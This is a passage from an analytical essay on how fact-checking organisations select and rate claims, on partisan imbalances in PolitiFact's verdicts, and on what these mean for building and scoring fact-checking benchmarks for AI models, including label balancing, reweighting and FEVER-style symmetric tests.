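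Markowitz and colleagues also report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Their method guarantees this for most of the data. The Post's database contains no statements that the Post considered true, so both organisations faulted any statement that appears in both lists. Only a search for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True could have revealed disagreement, and it found one of them in the Post's database. But the search matched only identical wording, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

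Their random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, with all kinds of ratings, was a fairer test. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of these and Snopes eight, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about any of them. The sample is small, though. Even if FactCheck.org disagreed with PolitiFact on 13% of claims, there would be a one in 20 chance of seeing no disagreement in 21.

All these studies look at claims that two organisations each decided to check and publish. In a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, three fact-checkers instead rated the same 207 articles, so none of them could skip the difficult ones. According to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news outlet, they were unanimous on only 49.3% of the articles, with a kappa of 0.38. Whole articles are harder to rate than single sentences, which explains some of the lower agreement. Still, the result suggests that fact-checkers agree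 so well in the other studies partly because they choose claims that are easy to agree on.

### Claims that only one organisation chose

Agreement on shared claims is evidence about rating, and it has almost nothing to say about selection. The invented Herald would agree with every honest fact-checker about every claim it published. Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Both Judge and Party?*, found something like this among six French fact-checkers, each of which belongs to a media outlet. They were less likely to check people on their own outlet's side of politics, and when they did, they more often picked statements that they went on to rate correct. That could in principle be lenient rating instead of friendly selection. But a later paper, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, says that these fact-checkers generally agreed when they assessed the same claim, which makes selection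 the likelier explanation. (American data gave Louis-Sidois similar results, although Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, put more weight on fame.)

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois also built a mathematical model of a fact-checker whose verdicts are always right and who can be biased only in choosing whom to check. It works like this:

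1. Two politicians argue over an issue. One of them may have no true fact to offer and can either admit it or invent one.
2. The fact-checker checks one of the two. A politician caught inventing a fact pays a price in reputation.
3. If the fact-checker only wants to catch falsehoods, any politician who invents more of them attracts more checks and becomes more careful. This continues until both are equally likely to be wrong.
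4. If the fact-checker is slightly keener to catch one politician, that politician becomes more careful than the other and ends up with a better record.

A good record can then be a sign of a hostile fact-checker. Under the model, either a strong bias towards Democrats or a weak bias towards Republicans could explain why PolitiFact checked Republicans more and faulted them more often between 2009 and 2013, so counts of correct verdicts don't reveal even the direction of a selection bias. The model also implies that an impartial fact-checker couldn't have produced that pattern, but this is doubtful because it assumes that politicians respond strongly to being checked and that fact-checkers never drop a claim because of how the research turned out. FactCheck.org and Full Fact both drop claims for that reason.

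Agreement between fact-checkers is better evidence about their ratings than about their choice of claims, but only for claims like the ones they share, which aren't typical. In Markowitz and colleagues' sample, all eight PolitiFact checks that Snopes had also covered were in FactCheck.org's archive and the Post's database too. A few prominent claims attract every fact-checker. In Lee and colleagues' data, 10,890 Snopes claims have no matching verdict from PolitiFact. If Snopes were wrong about 15% of those and almost none of the shared ones, about 14% of its archive would be wrong, but its measured agreement with PolitiFact would be the same.

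I don't want to overstate this, and neither should a critic: nothing in these studies suggests an error rate that high.

If only Snopes checked a viral hoax, its verdict is probably sound, because the two organisations agree about so many similar hoaxes. A single verdict on a half-true statistic from a speech is less reliable, because fact-checkers often disagree when they check the same claim of that kind.

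The agreement studies also don't rule out Uscinski's objection about shared bias, because people can agree as readily from shared prejudice as from shared facts. Two other studies offer some evidence against it. Markowitz and colleagues rechecked ten of Trump's statements themselves without consulting any fact-checker. All four researchers agreed on eight, and three of the four agreed on the other two, in line with the published verdicts. But ten statements is a very small sample, and four academics may share the journalists' outlook. Allen and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they used groups balanced between the parties, which shouldn't lean the way a one-sided newsroom does. They found that small groups of ordinary people could rate articles as well as the professionals did.

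A benchmark author could test the labels more directly by asking fact-checkers at other organisations to rate a random sample of claims that only one organisation had checked, without showing them its verdicts. AVeriTeC's second round of annotation came close to this. Adding raters from both parties would help separate shared bias from shared knowledge. The test would still cover only claims that somebody had chosen to check.

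## Political imbalance in who is checked, who is rated false and who is mentioned

Political scientists and partisan critics have counted PolitiFact's verdicts by party since at least 2009. Some count how often fact-checkers check each party's politicians, and others count how often they rate those politicians' statements false. A newer measure is how often false claims mention each party's politicians, whoever made the claims. People often quote one of these figures as if it were another.

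### Checks of members of Congress

Greene and colleagues counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of the US Congress in each year from 2018 to 2021, which gave them 2,170 member-years. Many earlier counts left out politicians who had no fact checks. The researchers then compared Republicans and Democrats who were similar in other ways, such as whether they held leadership posts, how often the Associated Press mentioned them, and how often they linked to unreliable websites.

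Republicans received 0.033 more checks a year than comparable Democrats, with a 95% interval of −0.094 to 0.160. Leaders, a group that included recent presidential candidates, received about two more checks a year than other members. Most members received no checks, and 20% received 90% of them all. Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, received more checks than all the members from 22 states combined.

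The party difference is very small compared with the effect of leadership. But the average member received only 0.38 checks a year, so at the top of the interval Republicans would still receive additional checks equal to 42% of that average. The study is good evidence against a large party effect but weaker evidence against a moderate one.

Comparing only members with similar links could hide extra checks of Republicans if they post more dubious material and PolitiFact checks them more as a result. That probably didn't happen here, because the raw counts also showed little sign of extra checks for Republicans, and the members with the most checks were Democrats.

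The Congress study also leaves out presidents, which is a bigger omission. According to a critical column in The Inter-Mountain (2025), PolitiFact has checked Donald Trump 1,124 times, while the average in the Congress study implies only about 820 checks of all members over the four years. Chuai and colleagues identified 8,053 statements by Republican politicians and 5,640 by Democratic ones in PolitiFact's whole archive from 2008 to 2023. Trump accounts for part of that gap, and governors, candidates and state politicians may account for more. A benchmark drawn from the archive can therefore contain many more Republican than Democratic statements even if PolitiFact treats members of Congress evenly.

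Greene and colleagues also warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may judge less famous politicians' claims poorly. Members from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming received no checks in four years, so a benchmark built from those years' checks would contain none of their claims.

### Verdicts by party

The best-known count of verdicts is the one political scientist Eric Ostermeier published on Smart Politics in 2011. Between January 2010 and January 2011, PolitiFact checked 191 statements by current or former Republican officeholders and 179 by Democratic ones. It rated 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones False or Pants on Fire. Ostermeier suspected that PolitiFact was seeking out Republican falsehoods.

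People who found roughly this ratio disagreed about what it meant. John Sides, another political scientist, had found almost the same three-to-one ratio in 2009 in a few dozen verdicts on healthcare claims. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he concluded that opponents of healthcare reform had been more dishonest than its supporters. A later count of 100 checks by George Mason University's Center for Media and Public Affairs found 32% against 11%, according to Poynter.

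The size of the gap also depends on where one cuts PolitiFact's scale. These figures come from Ostermeier's table of ratings:

| Ratings counted as false | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| False and Pants on Fire | 39% | 12% |
| Also Barely True (now Mostly False) | 53% | 25% |
| Also Half True | 69% | 58% |

PolitiFact gave its top rating, True, to about 15% of Republican statements and 16% of Democratic ones. Much of the difference between the parties lies in the middle of the scale, where 33% of Democratic statements but only 16% of Republican ones were rated Half True. Benchmarks built from the same articles can therefore differ in how they portray the parties. If half-truths count as false, the parties look fairly similar, but under the narrowest definition of false, the share of false statements is three times as high for Republicans as for Democrats.

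Ostermeier found a much smaller gap among commentators and campaign groups. PolitiFact rated 29% of conservatives' statements and 31% of liberals' False or Pants on Fire. General hostility to conservatives in the newsroom should have produced a gap here too, but these figures cover only 85 statements.

NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, has made more recent counts that combine Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire ratings. The 2025 figures are from its *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) and the 2026 figures are from its *Zero Lies!* (2026).

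| Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 2025 | 110 of 130 (85%) | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| January to March 2026 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |

NewsBusters has an obvious point of view, but PolitiFact's ratings are public, so anyone can recount them. Trump explains less of the gap than one might expect. Without the 54 checks of Trump, Republicans' figure for 2025 would still be 60 of 76, or 79%.

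The zero for Democrats is weaker evidence than the headline "Zero Lies!" suggests. If PolitiFact rates 29% of the Democratic claims it checks Mostly False or worse over the long run, a set of 11 checks would include no such ratings about one time in 40. Critics also naturally write about the quarters that look strange. PolitiFact has since rated a claim from a June 2026 advertisement by Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, Mostly False.

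PolitiFact usually replies that it doesn't try to measure honesty. Its founder, Bill Adair, wrote, "We are journalists, not social scientists," and explained that the site picks statements by news judgment. Ellen Hine, PolitiFact's audience chief, said that it tries to choose from all sides "without keeping count" and more often checks the party in power. NewsBusters quotes Adair arguing that Republicans lie more.

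Hine's rule fits the number of checks in 2025, when Republicans held the White House and Congress. It fits 2010 less well, because Democrats were in power then and the two parties were checked almost equally often. It also doesn't explain why the verdicts differ. One reader of Ostermeier's article suggested that parties out of power speak more loosely, which would account for the verdicts of 2010. But the gap in verdicts was even wider in 2025, when Republicans were in power.

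### How identical records can hide different behaviour

Here are two invented parties whose politicians each make 1,000 claims. Every verdict is correct.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| False claims checked | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| True claims checked | 9 of 900 (1%) | 9 of 800 (1.125%) |
| Selection ratio | 10 | 4.44 |
| Checked claims rated false | 10 of 19 (53%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |

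A fact-checker can favor one party even if it checks both equally often and rates the same share of their checked claims false. Suppose it checks each party 19 times and finds each wrong 10 times. If party B makes twice as many false claims as party A, each of party B's false claims is half as likely to be checked.

The same ambiguity applies to the parties' unequal records. In Ostermeier's data, the odds that a checked statement was rated False or Pants on Fire were about 4.5 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats. If PolitiFact's selection ratio was the same for both parties and 5% of Democrats' claims were false, the selection formula implies that 19% of Republicans' claims were false. If both parties were equally honest, PolitiFact's preference for false claims must have been 4.5 times as strong for Republicans. The gap would also appear if the odds that a claim was false and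 PolitiFact's preference for false claims were both roughly twice as high for Republicans. Counting more verdicts can't show which explanation is right. MinnPost (2011) said of Ostermeier's count that proving biased selection would require showing that PolitiFact ignored Democratic claims similar to the Republican ones it checked.

### Names inside the claims

Chuai and colleagues searched the text of all 35,014 statements in their PolitiFact and Snopes data for the names of 3,703 Republicans and Democrats, regardless of who made each claim. They found a name in 27% of the statements. False statements had 88.1% higher odds than true ones of mentioning mainly Democrats, and 26.5% lower odds of mentioning mainly Republicans. The difference for Democrats corresponds to mentions in roughly 14% of false statements and 8% of true ones.

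A false statement that names a Democrat is often an attack on that Democrat, such as the claim in the data that John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, had rigged opinion polls. Finding more Democrats named in false statements therefore does not mean that fact-checkers catch Democrats lying more often, which would be the opposite of Ostermeier's finding. If checked statements by Republicans are false more often, and politicians mostly attack the other side, we would expect false statements to name more Democrats.

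To test this, the researchers combined the party named in each statement with a count of words expressing contempt, anger or disgust. By this measure, false statements slightly favoured Republicans and true ones slightly favoured Democrats. Republican and Democratic politicians attacked the other party to a similar degree in their false statements.

The figure for Republicans is less reliable than the one for Democrats. The regression lets the gap vary with the number of months until the next election, so the headline percentages describe the election month, unless the researchers shifted the starting point of that variable without saying so. At the average of 11.6 months before an election, the same coefficients imply that false statements have about 80% higher odds of mentioning Democrats but only 9% lower odds of mentioning Republicans. A separate comparison by topic found no significant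 difference for Republicans.

Chuai and colleagues say their results don't prove bias by fact-checkers, because people on the political right may produce more of the viral falsehoods that need checking. They think separating the two explanations would probably require a representative sample of all misinformation in circulation.

### Honesty, selection or rating

The differences in counts between parties could reflect differences in how honest their politicians are, which claims PolitiFact selects, how it rates them, or some combination of these. Evidence that doesn't depend on PolitiFact's choices can help separate these explanations.

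Some evidence supports a real difference in behaviour between the parties. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* looked at the websites that politicians linked to. The share of Republicans' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. Nobody had selected these links for looking false, but someone still had to decide which websites were untrustworthy, and a politician can link to an untrustworthy website without repeating anything false.

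Community Notes on X offers a test with different judges. Users propose their own notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed and, where necessary, the content of the poster's posts.

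| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts on X received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. Democrats accounted for slightly more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394, even after Elon Musk bought the company, so posting volume doesn't explain the gap. A campaign by left-leaning volunteers also seems unlikely. If they had been attaching weak notes to Republicans' posts, a smaller share of those notes should have won approval from both sides than of the notes on Democrats' posts, but the share was larger.

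Since volunteers choose the posts and judge them, the leanings of professional fact-checkers can't directly explain this result. Republican posts may attract more notes because more people see them, since the comparison of posting rates counts posts and not views. The approval rule could also contribute, because it lets either side block a note. If Democrats blocked notes on their own side's posts more often than Republicans did, more of the helpful notes would be on Republican posts. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that journalists created the whole partisan gap. But because it covers ordinary users as well as politicians, it can't show how much of PolitiFact's gap comes from differences in honesty.

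The same researchers later analysed 1,671,841 requests on X for Grok or Perplexity to check a post (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026, *@Grok Is This True?*). Users of both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and both chatbots rated the Republican posts inaccurate more often. But the two chatbots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. Their ratings are also not fully independent of published fact checks, because the chatbots have probably learned from them and can find them online.

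Comparing newsrooms that cover the same politicians can reveal biased selection or rating. Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, did this for three American and three Indian fact-checkers, using about 35,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. They used GPT-3.5 to classify whether each article improved a politician's image, harmed it or did neither. The score is the number of positive portrayals minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to +1.

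| Fact-checker | Country | Politician | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | United States | Donald Trump | −0.48 |
| Check Your Fact | United States | Donald Trump | −0.48 |
| Snopes | United States | Donald Trump | −0.61 |
| Boom | India | Rahul Gandhi | −0.07 |
| Alt News | India | Rahul Gandhi | −0.28 |
| OpIndia | India | Rahul Gandhi | −0.66 |

All three rows are about Gandhi, who leads the opposition in India. OpIndia's articles about him are much harsher than Boom's, and the difference must come from which claims each newsroom chose or how it wrote about them, rather than from his honesty. OpIndia was also about 34 times as negative about Gandhi's Congress party as about the ruling BJP, while Alt News and Boom were somewhat more negative about the BJP.

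The American fact-checkers all portrayed Trump negatively, including Check Your Fact, which the conservative news site The Daily Caller founded. One would expect this if Trump says many false things, but the newsrooms could also share a habit of picking his worst statements.

The score measures tone, and a negative tone can be deserved. Accurate articles hurt Trump's image when they debunk a false claim he made, and help Joe Biden's when they debunk a false rumour about him. A score of zero would show neutrality only if politicians deserved equal amounts of praise and blame. Another result is more useful for benchmarks: the fact-checkers in each country wrote about almost the same politicians but chose different claims. At least half of the articles had no close match in topic at another organisation within 15 days. Swapping one publisher's archive for another's could therefore change many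 of the claims in a benchmark while leaving much the same politicians in it.

Fact-checkers seldom contradict each other outright when they check the same claim. They disagree mostly in the middle of the scale, which is also where PolitiFact put many Democratic statements in 2010. Ratings in that range could be biased even if no other newsroom would call any of them plainly wrong. Nobody seems to have rechecked the Half True and Barely True statements in Ostermeier's analysis with the speakers' names removed.

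### Names as cues for a model

A model can learn this imbalance, whatever its cause. In a benchmark built from PolitiFact's archive, a claim is more likely to be labeled false if the speaker is a Republican or if the claim names a Democrat. If the odds reported by Chuai and colleagues roughly hold for raw counts, about 82% of the statements that mainly mention Democrats are false, compared with 67% to 71% of those that mainly mention Republicans.

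Removing party labels from a benchmark doesn't remove this cue if the names stay. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on public figures, and all three recognised nearly every one, including the least-viewed third. They also matched slightly misspelled names to the right people. The models recalled people's gender and age almost perfectly, so they can probably recall famous politicians' parties nearly as well.

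A name may also affect the evidence a system finds. In Bakke and Heggelund's test of slanted searches, Llama refused to write in support of some claims, including some about Trump.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested the effect of a party label by keeping each claim fixed and changing only the label. The study attached PolitiFact claims on politically neutral subjects to invented accounts whose profiles included "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or no mention of party. It compared models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. This training made Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B more doubtful of Republican accounts than of Democratic ones, and had the opposite effect on OLMo-2 32B. The largest shift was equivalent to about 2.6 percentage points for a claim on which the model was undecided.

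These effects are small and their direction varies by model, so they don't support the general claim that AI fact-checkers distrust Republicans. The researchers treat the party results as secondary. They note that Democratic labels also made some models more trusting than no label did, which may be a response to people disclosing something about themselves.

Party labels have a clearer effect when models are asked for opinions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on parliamentary motions and changed only the party named as each motion's proposer. Some party names reduced support for an identical motion, and these negative effects were stronger and more consistent than the positive ones. However, voting on a party's motion is a different task from judging whether its politician stated a number correctly.

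### Models trained for truthfulness

An experiment from 2024 raised the possibility that training a model to prefer true statements also moves it to the left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, worked with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. The experiment had three steps:

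1. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, a set based on Wikipedia, a set of science questions, and a set of obvious facts that language models had written.
2. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style.
3. They compared the scores that the reward models gave to the two sides.

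In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually wider for larger models. Left-leaning statements scored much higher on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other training sets touched on political subjects, and the researchers removed what they found. They also checked whether wording could explain the result by training a simple model that used only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the set of obvious facts but no clear pattern on the other three, and the cause remained unknown.

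The political statements were mostly opinions and had no verdicts, so the higher score for left-leaning ones doesn't show that they were truer, or that the models would misjudge Republicans' factual claims. Fact-checkers' choice of claims can't explain the result either, because none of the four datasets came from a fact-checking archive. The models were small and are now old.

Later work suggests that the shift to the left comes more from training in general than from truthfulness. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that raw language models were close to neutral and that training them to follow instructions moved them left. Size made little difference among the open models tested, unlike in the 2024 experiment. Some models' scores also changed with the questionnaire, so a single score is limited evidence of a model's politics.

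*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that language models lean left because the usual training goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty overlap with values that people associate with the left. This argument is about values and doesn't predict which factual claims a model will get wrong. To find out whether a model judges both parties' claims equally well, a developer has to measure its errors on those claims.

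### Errors by party and label

Overall accuracy won't reveal such errors, and accuracy for each party may not either. Here is an invented test with 200 claims by each party's politicians:

| Speaker's party | False claims called false | True claims called true | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 133 of 140 (95%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 163 of 200 (81.5%) |
| Democratic | 33 of 60 (55%) | 130 of 140 (93%) | 163 of 200 (81.5%) |

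The model is 81.5% accurate on each party's claims, but most of its mistakes favour the Democrats. It labels half of the Republicans' true claims false, compared with 7% of the Democrats', and it labels 45% of the Democrats' false claims true, compared with 5% of the Republicans'. It may be relying heavily on party, because a rule that called every Republican claim false and every Democratic claim true would be right 70% of the time.

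A report therefore needs both recall and specificity for each party. Conversely, a model that ignores party can appear to treat the parties differently. AlDahoul and Zaki found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini called 68% to 70% of true PolitiFact claims false when given no information about who had posted them. The models' balanced accuracy implies that they correctly identified about 94% of the false claims. If a model with those rates judged Ostermeier's statements, excluding the middle ratings as AlDahoul and Zaki did, it would correctly judge about 66% of the Republican statements and 45% of the Democratic ones, only because a larger share of the Democratic statements were true.

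Some people would instead ask that a model call the same share of each party's claims false, whatever the facts are. A model that made no mistakes would fail this requirement on the invented test, where 70% of the Republican claims and 30% of the Democratic ones are false. To call half of each party's claims false, a model would have to accept at least 40 false Republican claims and reject at least 40 true Democratic ones, so its accuracy could be no higher than 80%.

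Requiring equal recall and specificity for both parties doesn't penalise a perfect model, but an imperfect model that meets this requirement can still give less reliable "false" verdicts for one party than for the other. If recall and specificity are both 80% for each party, 10% of the model's "false" verdicts on Republican claims are wrong (12 of 124), compared with 37% of those on Democratic claims (28 of 76). The difference comes from the share of each party's claims that are false, which in a real benchmark depends partly on editorial selection. It would disappear in a population where both parties made false claims equally often.

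The report also has to define what counts as a party's claim. A Republican's attack on a Democrat counts as a Republican claim if the table groups claims by speaker, but as a Democratic one if it groups them by who is named in the text. The two tables measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Viral posts by anonymous accounts can only be grouped by who is named.

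Recent claims may include too few true Republican statements to measure a model's specificity reliably. From June to October 2025, PolitiFact rated 62 statements by Republican officials, and only four of them were True or Mostly True, by NewsBusters' count. The first quarter of 2026 added two more. With six claims, one mistake changes a model's specificity by 17 percentage points. Older claims would provide more true statements, but models may have memorized their verdicts.

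## Which claims a benchmark should represent and how to sample them

Researchers who build a benchmark from a fact-checking archive can defend the choice with a short argument:

1. A benchmark should contain claims that matter.
2. Journalists spend their time on claims that matter.
3. So the claims that journalists check make a good benchmark.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues similarly argue that taking claims from fact-checkers guarantees that each claim was interesting enough to be worth a professional journalist's time.

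The first premise, that some claims matter more than others, is mostly right. A random sample of sentences from a parliament's records would contain a lot of thanks, dates and uncontroversial figures, and a mistake about a bus timetable does less harm than one about a vaccine. But the premise also applies to true claims, because a model that rejects an accurate safety warning can hurt someone as badly as one that accepts a false cure.

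Fact-checkers choose claims only partly by importance. They consider harm and reach, but they also need evidence that can settle a claim, so they left most of the 2022 rumours about voter suppression unchecked. Newsrooms also drop some claims that turn out to be true. This doesn't mean the claims are unimportant, since the newsrooms had thought them worth researching.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were right. A score is an average over claims, so it depends on the mix of claims as well as on whether each one is worth including. A set of individually important claims can still contain far too many viral rumours and no claims from Nebraska.

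The rival view is that a score should describe how well a system handles the claims it will meet in use, which is what most people want to know before they rely on it. But nobody has a list of those claims, and the mix changes with the news. A few disastrous mistakes will also barely change the average if most of the claims are true and easy.

### One test for a newsroom, another for an assistant

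Testing a system on an archive can show how well it handles the kind of claim that journalists choose. To estimate how often its users will get a wrong answer, a benchmark can sample claims from real use.

If a newsroom wants a tool to help its staff research the claims they have picked, its own archive is close to the right population, but staff will also use the tool on claims they later drop. The newsroom could fix this with fairly little effort by recording every claim its staff start on, including those that turn out to be true. Greene and colleagues similarly recommend that fact-checkers document which statements they evaluated and how they decided whether a statement was checkable.

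The archive is a much worse guide for a general assistant, whose users may ask about a medicine, a historical date or a company's accounts. Most of the claims they ask about may be true. Mistakes also have different consequences, because a journalist can catch a newsroom tool's false alarms before anyone acts on them.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues say that AVeriTeC isn't intended for designing automated content moderation. Quoting a model's AVeriTeC score as its general accuracy also goes beyond what they had in mind.

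### Evening out the labels

The simplest remedy is to keep every available true claim, as AVeriTeC did, but there are few of them. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyses 214,646 claims from ClaimReview that fact-checkers assessed between January 2019 and April 2024. Only 4.3%, or about 9,200 claims in 51 languages, were rated true or mostly true, compared with 76.3% rated false and 19.4% unclear.

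Researchers can also drop false claims until the labels are equally common. In the ClaimReview collection, this would discard about 94% of the false claims. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) aimed for 200 PolitiFact claims with each of the six ratings, but found only 165 rated True from January 2021 to October 2024.

Reweighting achieves the same balance without discarding any claims. In AVeriTeC's test split, each supported claim could carry the weight of 2.4 refuted ones. If every label gets the same total weight, the weighted accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

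*MultiCW* (2026), a benchmark for spotting claims that are worth checking, argues for balancing the labels. It accepts that uneven labels are realistic, but says benchmarks are for "standardized, controlled evaluation". That is a good reason to balance a test that compares models, but the score still doesn't estimate accuracy in use, because a test with equal shares is no closer to most real populations of claims than one where 62% are false.

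Balancing the labels also leaves the mix within each label unchanged, so a model can still do well by recognising the genre.

Adding true claims from another source can make this worse. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) merged two datasets of scientific and clinical claims into a benchmark of 2,035. All 152 claims labelled "contradict" come from one dataset, SciFact, and all 1,025 labelled "not enough evidence" come from the other, CliniFact. Both supply "support" claims. A program that could recognise only a claim's source would be right about 65% of the time if it answered "support" for SciFact and "not enough evidence" for CliniFact, compared with 50% if it answered "not enough evidence" for every claim.

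### Weighting claims by their chance of selection

A more ambitious remedy, used by survey researchers, is to weight each sampled item by one divided by its chance of being selected, so that it also represents similar items that were left out. This requires knowing each item's chance of selection.

For example, in the invented country from the selection model, fact-checkers published checks of 30 of the 500 false claims and 19 of the 9,500 true ones. Suppose a model correctly labels 27 of those 30 false claims and 14 of those 19 true ones.

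| | False claims | True claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the archive | 27 of 30 | 14 of 19 | 41 of 49 (84%) |
| Weight of each claim | 1 ÷ 0.06 = 16.7 | 1 ÷ 0.002 = 500 | |
| Correct after weighting | 450 of 500 | 7,000 of 9,500 | 7,450 of 10,000 (74.5%) |

The weighted figure is a better estimate of the model's accuracy on everything politicians said, but it is very imprecise. Each true claim in the archive represents 500 others, so one more mistake on one of them would lower the estimate by five percentage points.

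The weights also have to come from an outside list of claims. With the catalogue of 2022 election rumours, for example, a checked rumour about voter suppression would get a weight of 32 ÷ 6 = 5.3, and one about improbable results would get a weight of 1. But the catalogue contains no accurate claims, so it can't supply the most important weight, the one for accurate claims. The method also assumes that the checked claims resemble the unchecked ones in the same group. If fact-checkers chose the six voter-suppression rumours because they were the easiest to settle, giving each a weight of 5.3 makes the test too easy.

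Weighting can't correct for claims that fact-checkers never select, because a claim's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, and here that chance is zero. Suppose the invented country also has local politicians who made 2,000 claims that nobody checks. The model might get all of these right or all wrong, so its accuracy on the full 12,000 claims could be anywhere from 62% to 79%. Nothing in the archive can narrow that range.

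PolitiFact's checks of members of the US Congress have both problems. Greene and colleagues found that 23% of the checks were of members from West Virginia, Wisconsin and Vermont, which have 2.5% of the population. Researchers could match these states' share of the population by giving each of their checks about a twelfth of the weight of a check from elsewhere. But they can't use weighting to represent the four states whose members received no checks.

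### Claims written for the test

Researchers can also avoid journalists' choices by writing the claims themselves. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators produce 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, without knowing which sentence it came from. This gives researchers control over the labels and a known source of evidence.

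It also creates new cues. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model on FEVER using only the claims, without the evidence. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Much of this accuracy came from negation, because the easiest way to make a true sentence false is to add a "not". In the training data, claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted" 83% of the time, and those containing "yet to" 90% of the time.

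General knowledge could have explained some of the score, since it may allow a model to identify false claims without seeing evidence. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model with word representations that started out random, so they contained no information from other texts. It still scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% for a version with pretrained representations.

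They then built a test in which the wording of a claim couldn't help. One of their examples starts with the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a Wikipedia sentence that says so. They added the claim that Roth is an American actor and an invented sentence to match:

| | Real sentence: Roth is English | Invented sentence: Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
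| Claim: Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim is paired with one piece of evidence that supports it and one that refutes it, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than 50%. Three models that read both claim and evidence had scored between 81% and 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, but scored between 56% and 59% on the new pairs. They had apparently learnt to rely heavily on the claim and little on the evidence.

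Schuster and colleagues also tried reweighting the training data, giving more weight to claims that contain a give-away phrase but have the opposite label. This raised accuracy on the new pairs by a little over three points. On the ordinary claims, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points for one model and 4.8 for another.

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, got larger gains by training models further on about 700 symmetric examples. BERT's accuracy rose from 75% to 87% on symmetric claims but fell from 87% to 79% on FEVER. When they penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task, accuracy was 85% on symmetric claims and 82% on FEVER. They attribute the drop on FEVER to the extra training data, which had only two of the three labels. Some of the drop could also have occurred because the model relied less on cues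 that had inflated its original score.

Real claims also contain cues to their verdicts, as X-Fact's claim-only results showed. Thorne and Vlachos consider the cues in FEVER a bigger problem because they come from annotators' shortcuts, while those in real claims reflect political viewpoints. The difference matters less to someone reading a score, since either kind of cue can raise the score without the model checking any evidence.

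Half of the symmetric test's evidence is invented, so a model that knows about Tim Roth, or looks him up, will seem to make mistakes. This makes the test useless for current assistants that search the web, though it still suits a model that must judge only the text it is given.

VitaminC, a later dataset, reduces this problem by using real Wikipedia edits. According to *TRUE* (2022), annotators saw a sentence before and after a factual revision and wrote two claims. The old sentence supports one claim and refutes the other, and the new sentence does the reverse. The evidence is therefore real text, although one version is out of date or was wrong.

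### True and false twins of real claims

The same idea works with claims from a fact-checker's archive. For each false claim, the researchers write a true version about the same subject. If the test includes both versions, a politician's name or a topic appears equally often with each label, so neither helps predict the label.

*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) used a variant of this method for claims about images, where a typical falsehood is a real photograph with the wrong place or date. GPT-4o wrote true captions from the fact-checkers' findings about each image, and these captions replaced the original claims in a random half of the suitable cases. The new captions averaged 109 characters, compared with 77 for the real claims, and usually named more people and places. A model trained on this data could learn to treat long captions full of names as true, so Geng and colleagues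 advise against training on the balanced version.

They think it is still safe for testing, because the macro F1 of two models that hadn't been trained on the data changed by at most three points between the balanced and unbalanced versions. This is reassuring, but macro F1 changes with the base rate, so similar scores don't show that the two versions are equally hard.

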